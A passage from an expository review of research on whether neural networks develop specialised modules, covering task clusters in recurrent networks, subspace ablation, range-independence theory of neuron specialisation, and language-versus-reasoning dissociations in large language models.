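Two of the tasks each depend on one cluster of their own and one they share with other tasks, so it would be wrong to call these clusters task modules. In both tasks, the network receives stimuli in two senses and has to compare their strengths in one sense while ignoring the other. Silencing one cluster ruined the task that relied on the first sense, and silencing a second ruined the task that relied on the second sense, which is a double dissociation between the tasks. But silencing a third cluster damaged every comparison task. The first two clusters select the input,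 and the third computes the decision.

### Why the activation function matters

The clusters were not inevitable. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function made the greatest difference to the number of clusters. Over 80% of the networks with softplus or a similar function had more than five clusters. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is never negative and has no upper limit. About 80% of those with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the fewest the method could report. (All the tanh networks that learned the 20 tasks also had a more elaborate, gated design, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

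Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks had similar clusters after all, but along directions that did not line up with single neurons. They argue that computations that might interfere with each other need activity patterns at right angles. Two patterns are at right angles if multiplying their values neuron by neuron and adding up the products gives zero. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, since 1 − 1 = 0, even though both patterns use both neurons. Without negative values, the sum can be zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns. A softplus network that also has to keep its activity low is therefore pushed towards using separate neurons for these computations.

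This explanation is plausible for softplus and ordinary tanh. It fits the 2019 results less well for tanh cut off at zero, which is never negative but usually produced few clusters.

The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues taught a network its tasks one after another, while protecting the connections that earlier tasks relied on, more of its neurons served both of the tasks they compared than in a network trained on everything at once. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks looked more like the network trained one task at a time. The monkeys had practised for months, so heavy practice doesn't necessarily give each task its own neurons.

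### A memory that two tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 similar tasks to find out what the clusters compute. They looked for *fixed points*, patterns of activity that stay the same while the input is constant. The arrangement of these points largely determines how nearby activity changes. They use the term *dynamical motif* for an arrangement that carries out one computation, such as storing a direction or deciding between two categories.

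The motif that stores a direction is a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Activity near the ring settles onto it and then stays roughly in place.

Two tasks that share the ring illustrate this. In both, a stimulus appears and vanishes, and the network has to wait before answering. In the direct task it answers with the direction of the stimulus, and in the reversed task with the opposite direction. If the stimulus is at 90°, the correct answer is 90° in the direct task and 270° in the reversed task.

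| Stage | Direct task | Reversed task |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus present | Activity moves towards the pattern for 90° | Activity moves towards the pattern for 270° |
| Stimulus gone | Activity stays at 90° on the ring | Activity stays at 270° on the same ring |
| Signal to answer | The ring shifts to where the output can read it, giving 90° | The ring shifts in the same way, giving 270° |

The tasks differ only while the stimulus is present. After that, a reversed trial with a stimulus at 90° is much the same as a direct trial with a stimulus at 270°, because the network has to remember 270° in both.

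To check that this was one ring and not two similar ones, Driscoll and colleagues changed the task signal from one task to the other in steps of 5% and located the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly and never broke up. This method is better at showing that tasks share a part than that they don't, because fixed points that jump along one path between two task signals might still change smoothly along another.

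A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain why tasks share motifs, since networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared them. In the networks trained on faces and objects, competition for a limited number of filters seemed likely to have made the two tasks use separate mechanisms. In the recurrent networks, related tasks shared motifs even with plenty of spare neurons, so sharing probably depends more on how much the tasks have in common than on how many neurons are available.

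Silencing clusters had the effects this account predicts. Silencing the cluster that shifts the ring for a delayed answer harmed only tasks with delayed answers, both direct and reversed. Silencing the cluster for reversed stimuli hardly affected the direct tasks. But clusters match motifs only approximately, because the cut-off between clusters was somewhat arbitrary and Driscoll and colleagues sometimes had to silence two neighbouring clusters together.

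The most persuasive test was whether a network could reuse its motifs in a new task. Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on just two tasks, one involving reversal without memory and the other memory without reversal. They then froze every connection and trained only the input that signals the new task, which required both memory and reversal. These networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks previously trained on memory but not reversal learned slowly and unevenly, and those with no earlier training learned slowly or failed. This is close to what Michael Anderson means by neural reuse, since the new task needed no new connections among the network's neurons.

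Three of the 15 tasks had a stage unlike anything in the others, and separate neurons handled that stage. One of these tasks required the network to respond in the reversed direction as soon as the stimulus appeared. These tasks are eccentric in something like Fodor's sense, but only relative to the rest of the training. If the set had included several other tasks requiring immediate reversal, they would presumably have shared that stage.

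Work on a different family of tasks fits this pattern. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. Four kinds produced activity in largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because the options were presented one after another, used a subspace nearly orthogonal to the others. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) reports that in monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks, the same subspaces of brain activity carried the relevant information in more than one task. Both results concern where information appears, so they are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the damage and learning experiments.

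If the natural unit is a step that several tasks share, which might be remembering a position or comparing two options, a network could be thoroughly modular and still have no part specific to chess.

### Three ways to look for a module

Saha and colleagues returned to the tanh networks, which seemed to have no modules when Yang and colleagues examined neurons one at a time. They trained new networks of 256 neurons, some with softplus and some with tanh, on 11 of the tasks. Every network got over 95% of trials right on each task.

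Their method looks for a map that rewrites the network's 256 activity values as 256 new ones and divides these into three blocks: one for task A, one for task B and a remainder. They train the map so that a simple linear readout can produce the right answers to task A from the first block alone, and the right answers to task B from the second. They do this under three rules, each looser than the last:

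1. The map may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a group of whole neurons.
2. The map may rotate the activity, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to those in the other blocks.
3. The map may be any reversible linear map within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

The earlier example of two signals stored as the sum and difference of two neurons needs only a rotation, but other arrangements need the third rule. Suppose neuron 1 outputs A + B and neuron 2 outputs B. If A is 6 and B is 2, the neurons output 8 and 2, and later neurons can recover A by subtracting the second output from the first. Removing A alone means subtracting 6 from neuron 1, which leaves 2 and 2. Removing B alone means subtracting 2 from both neurons, which leaves 6 and 0. These two changes are 45° apart in direction, so no rotation can separate the signals cleanly.

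The limit on stretching matters because a map that magnified one direction enormously could recover information too faint for the network to use.

Saha and colleagues then tested each block by ablation. At every step of a trial, they applied the map, set one block to zero, reversed the map and let the network continue. They used 500 new trials per task and calculated the double-dissociation score described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1. The tasks in the table are reversal and comparison.

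| What the blocks consist of | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by their selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of neurons strongly preferred one of the two tasks, and removing groups of whole neurons was enough to produce a clear double dissociation. In the tanh network, 30% of neurons did, but removing them damaged the other task so much that the dissociation score was zero. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the score only to 0.08, compared with 0.47 for directions at any angle.

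So the tanh network did have separate parts for these two tasks, and testing its neurons had missed them. In the softplus column, the best map found under the third rule scored 0.70, while the best rotation found scored 0.73. The third rule allows every rotation, so its best map should score at least as well as the best rotation. The search evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low score may sometimes reflect a poor search.

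### Tasks that overlap

Saha and colleagues chose reversal and comparison because the two tasks share no computation beyond receiving a stimulus and giving an answer. The pair is therefore a good test of whether the method can find a separation that ought to exist, but a poor guide to how often tasks separate. They tested three of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven tasks. The table gives each pair's best score under the third rule across all the settings they tried.

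| Pair of tasks | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal and comparison | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Comparison and comparison with a delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Comparison and comparison while ignoring a second sense | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Driscoll and colleagues' account predicts the low scores, because the last two pairs share the machinery for comparing stimuli. The scores don't show that the network lacks modules for these tasks. Suppose it had completely separate parts for comparing and remembering. Removing the memory part would harm only the delayed task, but removing the comparing part would harm both. The delayed task needs everything the plain task needs, so no ablation could harm the plain task alone, and the score would have to be zero. A test for double dissociation between tasks can therefore miss modules for the steps within them.

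The same problem would arise if we compared chess with a skill whose steps are all used in chess. To find parts, it would be better to compare individual steps, such as remembering a position and judging which of two positions is better.

### Could the trained map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues trained the map to separate the tasks, so some of the separation may come from the map rather than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, maps of unlimited flexibility can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, such maps made networks with random weights appear to carry out a chosen algorithm almost perfectly.

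Saha and colleagues tested the map on data kept out of its training, as is usual. This guards against a map that has merely memorised its training trials, but it isn't enough by itself, because the overly flexible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also worked on new data. Their result also depends heavily on the restriction to linear maps and on the ablation.

The overlapping pairs are the best evidence that linear maps can't produce a double dissociation for every pair of tasks. Saha and colleagues used equally flexible maps for these pairs on the same networks and got scores near zero. They selected the best settings for the reversal and comparison pair, which probably inflates its score a little. But with 500 trials per task, chance typically shifts an accuracy by only about two points, so selection could hardly account for a score of 0.47.

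They ran more direct controls on ten other tanh networks, each given noisy evidence about motion and colour and required to report whichever one a signal specified. Neither groups of neurons nor rotations separated motion from colour, so the case for modules depends entirely on the loosest rule. The trained maps averaged 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Removing each block had the following effects, where guessing would give 50%.

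| What is removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Removing the motion block reduced performance on motion almost to chance and barely affected colour, and removing the colour block did nearly the reverse. Both also depend on the rest of the network, so the network is only partly modular.

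These networks also show why ablation is useful: a direction that predicts a variable well may have little effect on performance. Saha and colleagues found that the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence accounted for 77% of its variation, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### What was not ablated

Saha and colleagues report in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". But their evidence for those models comes from retrieval, the nearest-neighbour test described earlier, not from ablation.

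Saha and colleagues tested syntax and semantic subspaces in the language model GPT-2 XL by checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbour in each shared its grammatical pattern or its meaning. When the subspaces were groups of neurons, the intended subspace did no better than the other. When they were defined by linear maps, the syntax subspace was much better at finding sentences with the same grammar, and the semantic subspace was much better at finding paraphrases. Paraphrases often share words, which explains part of the second result.

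In a similar control on an image model, Saha and colleagues shuffled the labels for content and style, and the separation almost disappeared, so the maps do pick up real structure. But the motion direction was real structure too, and removing it made almost no difference. For vision, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and testing whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects while still judging texture. Until someone does this, and the equivalent for grammar and meaning, the evidence for separate mechanisms is much stronger in the small recurrent networks than in the large models.

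## Which training data lead neurons to specialise

In the recurrent networks, neurons that couldn't output negative numbers usually divided into groups for different tasks, while tanh neurons mixed the tasks together. But neurons that can't output negative numbers don't always specialise, because the training data matter too. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly which data produce specialised neurons in a very simple network. It studies variables, which are single numbers such as an object's distance from a wall, rather than whole tasks. Two variables get separate neurons if their extreme values occur in enough combinations, even if the variables are strongly correlated.

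### What a mixed neuron costs

The network is an autoencoder: it takes in some numbers, encodes them in its neurons, and has to reproduce the original numbers from that code. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, the offset. No output can be negative, just as a brain cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second. Many networks would satisfy these rules, and Dorrell and colleagues looked for the one with the lowest cost:

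cost = average total of the squared outputs + λ × total of the squared weights

The first term stands for the energy a brain uses for firing, and the second for the energy it uses for connections. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the variables s₁ and s₂ each average zero and are uncorrelated. A mixed neuron outputs w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The offset b has to be just large enough to raise the lowest value of the weighted sum to zero, since anything more wastes energy. The alternative is two neurons, one that outputs w₁s₁ + b₁ and one that outputs w₂s₂ + b₂. With angle brackets for an average over the data, the activity costs are:

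mixed: w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b²

separate: w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b₁² + b₂²

The first two terms are the same in both, so the mixed neuron is cheaper exactly when b² < b₁² + b₂².

If both weights are 1 and the data are the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the sum s₁ + s₂ falls as low as −2, so the mixed neuron needs an offset of 2. If the data are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the sum never falls below −1, so an offset of 1 is enough. In both cases each separate neuron needs an offset of 1.

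| Data | b² | b₁² + b₂² | Activity cost, mixed | Activity cost, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners of a square | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Four points of a diamond | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Separate neurons are more efficient for the square and the mixed neuron is more efficient for the diamond, although the variables are uncorrelated in both. This is because the mixed neuron has to allow for both variables being at their lowest value at once, which can happen in the square but not in the diamond.

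One mixed neuron can't represent both variables, because different pairs of values can have the same sum. The network would need a second neuron, perhaps for the difference s₁ − s₂. In each dataset the difference needs the same offset as the sum, so adding this neuron doesn't change the result. The weight penalty doesn't change it either, because the sum and difference neurons need no more weight than two separate neurons that represent the variables equally strongly.

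The theory predicts only whether single neurons specialise. A network of sum and difference neurons could still be modular, as Saha and colleagues found the tanh networks partly were when they ablated directions instead of neurons.

### Missing corners

For any number of variables, the rule compares the squared offset that each possible mixture needs, adjusted for correlations, with the total of the squared offsets that separate neurons would need. If the adjusted value is larger than that total for every mixture, each neuron in the most efficient network encodes only one variable. If it is not larger for even one mixture, at least some neurons in the most efficient network are mixed.

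To write this in symbols, first subtract each variable's average, and flip its sign if it falls further below zero than it rises above it. The condition is then

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes at least two variables, where each minimum is the lowest value in the data. The balance λ between activity and weights doesn't appear, so it makes no difference to the result.

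With two variables, the condition can be pictured by plotting every example as a point and stretching a rubber band around them all. If the variables are uncorrelated and each has a minimum of −1, the neurons specialise when the band encloses a circle of radius 1. The band around the square just encloses this circle, while the band around the diamond cuts through it. A square could lose the tips of its corners and the neurons would still specialise, as long as the band stayed outside the circle.

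Correlation turns the circle into a tilted ellipse, but often doesn't change whether the variables get separate neurons. Suppose the data are again the four corners of the square, but the two variables have the same sign in 90% of examples, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The left-hand side of the condition is then 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 for the sum and 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 for the difference. Both exceed 2, so separate neurons are still more efficient. Dorrell and colleagues proved that variables always separate if every combination of their extreme values occurs, a property they call range independence.

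The condition can be very sensitive to individual data points. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which deleting one point switched the best network from one with separate neurons to one with mixed neurons. Across many other datasets, the condition correctly predicted which ones would produce separate neurons, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

This sensitivity comes partly from the assumption that the network reproduces its input perfectly. In one simulation, one corner of the square made up 1% of the examples. The neurons specialised as the theory predicts when errors were penalised heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network got the rare corner wrong and mixed the variables.

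The theory also assumes that the variables arrive separately. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends it to inputs that already blend the variables, as when several microphones in a room each pick up a blend of two voices. If the variables arrive in similar blends, the penalty on weights favours encoding them in similar ways. This can make the best network mix variables it would otherwise separate, or occasionally separate variables it would otherwise mix.

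### Tests in less simple networks

The proofs cover linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear ones to see whether the same pattern held. In their what-and-where task, the input is a 9 × 9 image divided into nine square regions, with one pixel switched on. The network must output the pixel's region ("where") and its position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. It has 25 neurons between input and output.

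When the data contained all 81 combinations, the neurons divided into one group for "what" and another for "where", provided that training penalised large weights and high activity and that the neurons' outputs couldn't be negative. When Dorrell and colleagues removed the penalties and allowed negative outputs, each neuron responded to both "what" and "where". They removed these constraints together, so the experiment shows that at least one was necessary but not which.

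They then removed combinations of "what" and "where" from one corner of the range. Removing one made no difference, but removing more produced mixed neurons. Removing or duplicating combinations along the diagonals caused less mixing, even when it made "what" and "where" just as statistically dependent on each other. The pattern was similar in an autoencoder for three variables and in a larger network that learned to encode images. All these tests measured selectivity, and none involved ablation.

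Recurrent networks that have to produce two waves at once provide another example. If one wave is twice as fast as the other and both start at a peak, they never reach their lowest points together, because cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. One corner of their joint range is therefore missing, and the linear network with the lowest total penalty mixes the waves in its neurons if the penalty on weights is large enough. If the faster wave is instead √2 times as fast, the two eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the network with the lowest penalty represents them in separate neurons.

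The theory may also explain why two experiments on rats disagreed about grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In the first experiment, rewards rotated the grid but the cells still encoded only position. In the second, the grid warped towards the rewards. Rats in the first experiment sometimes searched for rewards in random places, but in the second the possible reward sites stayed fixed all day, so many combinations of position and distance from a reward never occurred. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to report both position and displacement from the reward, and the neurons stayed specialised until every room had fixed reward sites. This fits the two experiments well, but Dorrell and colleagues knew the results of both in advance.

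They also describe how specialised neurons can look mixed. Suppose a network tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and each neuron encodes one object. An experimenter who knows about only two of the objects will find that a neuron for the third responds a little to both, and may wrongly conclude that it combines them. Similarly, in a chess network, a neuron that tracks king safety could seem to mix the number of pieces left with the queen's position if the experimenter measured only those two.

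### Sparsity and competition

Engineers can encourage specialisation without changing the data by changing how much training penalises sharing. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network to compute five results from the same two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Training penalised the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, making the network sparse.

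They silenced each weight in turn to see how much the result on each task changed, then kept only the weights that mattered most for one task. The remaining network still did well on that task but did worse on the others. Like the transfer tests on circuits, this doesn't show that removing those weights would leave the other tasks unaffected.

A fairly strong penalty raised the score for how far each weight served one result from 0.277 to 0.883 in the last hidden layer, but the first layer remained mostly shared. Penalising the squares of the weights worked much less well, probably because the square of a small weight is tiny, so small weights survive. This fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, who also penalise squared weights but find that the penalty on activity causes the separation.

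The range of the data can't be the whole explanation here, because the five answers don't occur in every combination. For instance, a² and b² together determine ab. The network's design may have helped, since each result has its own output neurons and the last layer is closest to them.

Shi and colleagues could also recombine the parts without further training. To compute a(a + b), they used the addition part to find a + b, then passed the result and a to the multiplication part. With a strong enough penalty, this worked at least as well as the full network's own method. This is a small example of neural reuse, although the experimenters made the new connections themselves.

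Competition between groups of neurons can have a similar effect. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided one layer of an image classifier into four groups and, for each image, switched off all but the most active group. Training rewarded a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the groups overall. Images from related classes, such as different kinds of dog, came to share a group, although nobody had assigned them to one. Two classes from the same broad category used the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy fell slightly, from 58.8% to 57.8%.

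The ablation results are less impressive. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each image class to the group it used most, then removed one group at a time. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for two layers. For the ordinary network, they treated blocks of neurons as groups.

| Network and layer | Fall on the group's own classes | Fall on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
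| With competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| With competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition made the groups far more selective but hardly changed the effect of ablation. Only the third layer gives good evidence that the network depended on its groups in a more specialised way. Competition in the first layer reduced accuracy, which suggests that different classes need to share early processing. Faces and objects also separated mainly in later layers.

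A stricter form of competition allows only one neuron in each group to be active at a time. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) proves that if such a network solves enough varied tasks perfectly, each neuron stands for one value of one variable, such as the colour red. The proof assumes that the groups match the variables in number and size, and that every combination of values can occur. Training can also fail to find a perfect solution. In one experiment with 30 tasks, it found one in three of five runs.

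### Separate wiring with shared work

Dividing a network's wiring into modules before training leads the modules to specialise only when the separation is extreme. Béna and Goodman found this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using networks of two 25-neuron modules. Each module saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). A module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only that digit's parity, which takes one bit.

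Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. A standard measure of how separate the wiring is, called Q, is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when the modules are cut off from each other. Researchers would usually call a network with Q above 0.4 very modular. Here that means fewer than 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules, or less than a ninth. Even so, each module came to carry a good deal of information about the other's digit.

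Limiting the number of neurons and connections had more effect. When both modules received both digits, they specialised if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Dividing the work had little benefit when the network had plenty of neurons and connections.

The data also mattered, because the modules did not specialise when the two digits were usually the same. Correlated variables can still separate, but examples with different digits become rare as the correlation rises, and a network that tolerates some errors can neglect the few that remain, as it did with the corner that made up 1% of the data.

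Specialisation also changed within a single trial. Modules with many connections between them were specialised at first and became much less so as soon as they exchanged information. An experimenter who measured only once could conclude that the modules were specialised or that they were not, depending on when they measured.

### Why an odd domain may not separate

These results count against Fodor's inference. In the what-and-where task, the network always had to report the same two variables. Removing enough combinations of their values from one corner of the data turned specialised neurons into mixed ones, although neither variable became more or less eccentric. Shi and colleagues also changed whether neurons specialised by penalising connections more heavily, without changing the data.

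Whether variables are eccentric does not determine the range of combinations in which their values occur. Colour and shape matter in many domains, but almost any shape can have almost any colour, so they are good candidates for separate neurons. The number of pieces on a chessboard and the number of moves played are of little use outside chess. A game starts with all its pieces and loses them as it goes on, so the two numbers are rarely both low in the opening or both high in the endgame. A network that needed both might well mix them in the same neurons.

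Eccentricity could still matter indirectly, because the results from networks trained on faces and objects suggest that a domain that needs special features gains little from sharing with other domains.

Applying the theory to a whole domain is an extrapolation. The theory covers only how a network represents variables, while chess involves a great many variables and also the computations that turn them into a move. Dorrell and colleagues partly extend the theory by proving that variables made of several numbers, such as a position in a room, also separate if they are range-independent. They don't have an exact condition for when such variables mix, and they prove nothing about separate mechanisms for choosing moves.

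A rough extrapolation to chess gives no clear answer. Chess is equally unusual however a language model represents its absence, but the result depends on that representation. Text about chess seldom contains recipes, so the model will rarely have to represent a strong attack and a wet dough together. If it represents the absence of chess by a middle value, halfway between a good position and a bad one, the data resemble the diamond and mixed neurons are more efficient. If it represents absence by the lowest value, the data resemble the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Separate neurons then need no offset and are more efficient.

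Language models also only partly meet the theory's conditions. Developers usually penalise large weights during training but not high activity, and the residual stream can hold negative numbers. The theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a language model has chess neurons.

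## Language and three kinds of reasoning in large language models

Theory can't settle whether a language model has separate mechanisms for different skills, so researchers have looked inside the models. They began with a division far broader than chess, between knowing a language and thinking. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2024) distinguishes formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to do things with language, such as reasoning or understanding what other people think. For example, a model that writes "the keys is rusty" lacks formal competence, while "the brick floated across the pond" is grammatical but shows a lack of functional competence.

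The distinction comes from neuroscience. In most people, a network of regions in the left hemisphere responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, computer code or reasoning about other people's minds. Some people with global aphasia, a nearly complete loss of language, can still do arithmetic and play chess. People therefore don't seem to need the brain's language network to play chess, though they may still rely on general reasoning, as Fodor assumed.

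Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models need a similar division to use language as people do. Engineers could build in this division, for example by connecting a language model to a calculator, or it could emerge during training. They accept that a system without the division could in principle behave the same way, since the brain is only one example of a system that works.

### Little overlap but better transfer

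In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five of their ten tasks test knowledge of the language itself, such as choosing "is" or "are" and forming the plural of a made-up word. The other five include naming a country's capital and remembering which box holds an apple. For each task, they built a circuit from the most influential connections between components, adding more until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuit for "is" and "are" needed only 0.71% of the connections on average.

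The circuits overlapped little. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a language task and a functional task. In the human brain, the same network handles grammar and word meaning, so if the models had a similar network, the circuits for the language tasks should have overlapped much more.

Most of the connections the circuits shared were between MLP blocks, because every circuit included every MLP block, though perhaps different neurons within it. Removing the connections common to all circuits at least halved each circuit but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

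Testing each circuit on other tasks divided the tasks more clearly than measuring overlap between circuits did, although circuits transferred poorly even between tasks of the same kind. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five language tasks formed their own group. The grouping was clearer still for circuits made of whole components or neurons. Overlap can miss such a division if two grammar circuits share a few crucial connections but differ in hundreds of minor ones.

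All the functional tasks were written in English, so their circuits might have overlapped with the language circuits simply because the model had to read the question. To check this, Hanna and colleagues also tested sums written in symbols and a task of repeating random fragments of text. The overlap with language tasks was still about 0.09, so the use of English explains little of it.

### Units that respond to sentences

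In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find language regions in brain scans. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings. Each unit is a single number in the residual stream, not a neuron in an MLP block.

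Setting these units to zero severely damaged language ability in all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", one model continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units set to zero instead, it finished the sentence normally.

Only three of the ten models AlKhamissi and colleagues tested showed evidence of specialised units for mathematical reasoning, and only four showed it for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. To look for these units, they compared hard sums with easy ones for mathematics, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs for theory of mind.

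*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the reasoning tests on more and larger models. The units selected using sums mattered more for theory of mind than the units selected using stories about beliefs. Removing the least active units sometimes did more harm than removing the most active ones. The method evidently can't separate these two kinds of reasoning.

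Even the language result is open to doubt. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few units in a language model have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity will tend to select these units, and zeroing them could cripple a model whatever their function. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that removing the language units left models unable to do any task posed in words. We would expect this if the models could no longer process the question, but also if they had stopped working altogether.

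### Attribution patching on one sum

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked instead for neurons that affect the answer. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which they link to a network in the human brain:

- Language has 8 tasks, mostly about grammar.
- Formal reasoning has 20 tasks on arithmetic, logic and computer code.
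- Physical reasoning has 9 tasks, such as judging whether an object will float.
- Social reasoning has 9 tasks, such as judging how Wei feels after Ali praises or shames him in front of the class.

The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each problem is a pair of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15" (101) and "86 + 16" (102).

Their method, *attribution patching*, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the choice between the two answers:

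1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every MLP neuron at the last position before the answer.
2. Measure how strongly the model favours 101 over 102, as the difference between the scores it gives them.
3. Calculate how fast this preference would change if a neuron's output rose slightly. This rate is the neuron's gradient, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron.
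4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's outputs on the two prompts.

In symbols:

score = (output on original prompt − output on alternative prompt) × gradient

The following table uses invented numbers for three neurons.

| Neuron | Output for 86 + 15 | Output for 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

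Neuron A's score means that replacing its output with its output for 86 + 16 would lower the preference for 101 by about 0.6. Neuron B responds to the change in the sum but has no effect on the answer. Neuron C affects the answer but responds the same way to both sums.

The score is an estimate because it assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the change. It is faster to compute than ablating neurons one at a time, which would take a separate run for each of the 1.3 million MLP neurons in even the smallest of the six models.

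Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. This left 1,311 neurons per task in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

### Overlap and ablation

The top neurons for two tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on these overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because the researchers set the number of groups to four, the result doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

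They then tested the neurons by ablation, taking the top neurons for one task and running the model on a different task. On each problem, they replaced those neurons' outputs with the outputs from the alternative version of that problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they didn't.

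| Source of the ablated neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average fall of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1, which is still far larger than the fall on tasks in other domains.

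The double dissociation is clearest for language. Its neurons hardly affected reasoning, and neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where a difference as large as the one in the table could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.07).

Ablating language neurons left reasoning intact here but stopped every task in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment, probably because the two experiments removed very different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed 1% of the numbers in the residual stream, which every later component takes as input. Han and colleagues replaced the values of only 0.1% of MLP neurons, and used realistic values instead of zeros. These neurons help the model choose between forms such as "boy" and "boys", and a model could lose that ability and still understand a question about floating.

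In one example, Han and colleagues zeroed a larger set of language neurons while a model explained how heat ages a rubber band. The physics stayed correct but the grammar got worse, and zeroing physical-reasoning neurons had the opposite effect. This example covers only one question in one model.

### Word meanings, templates and answers

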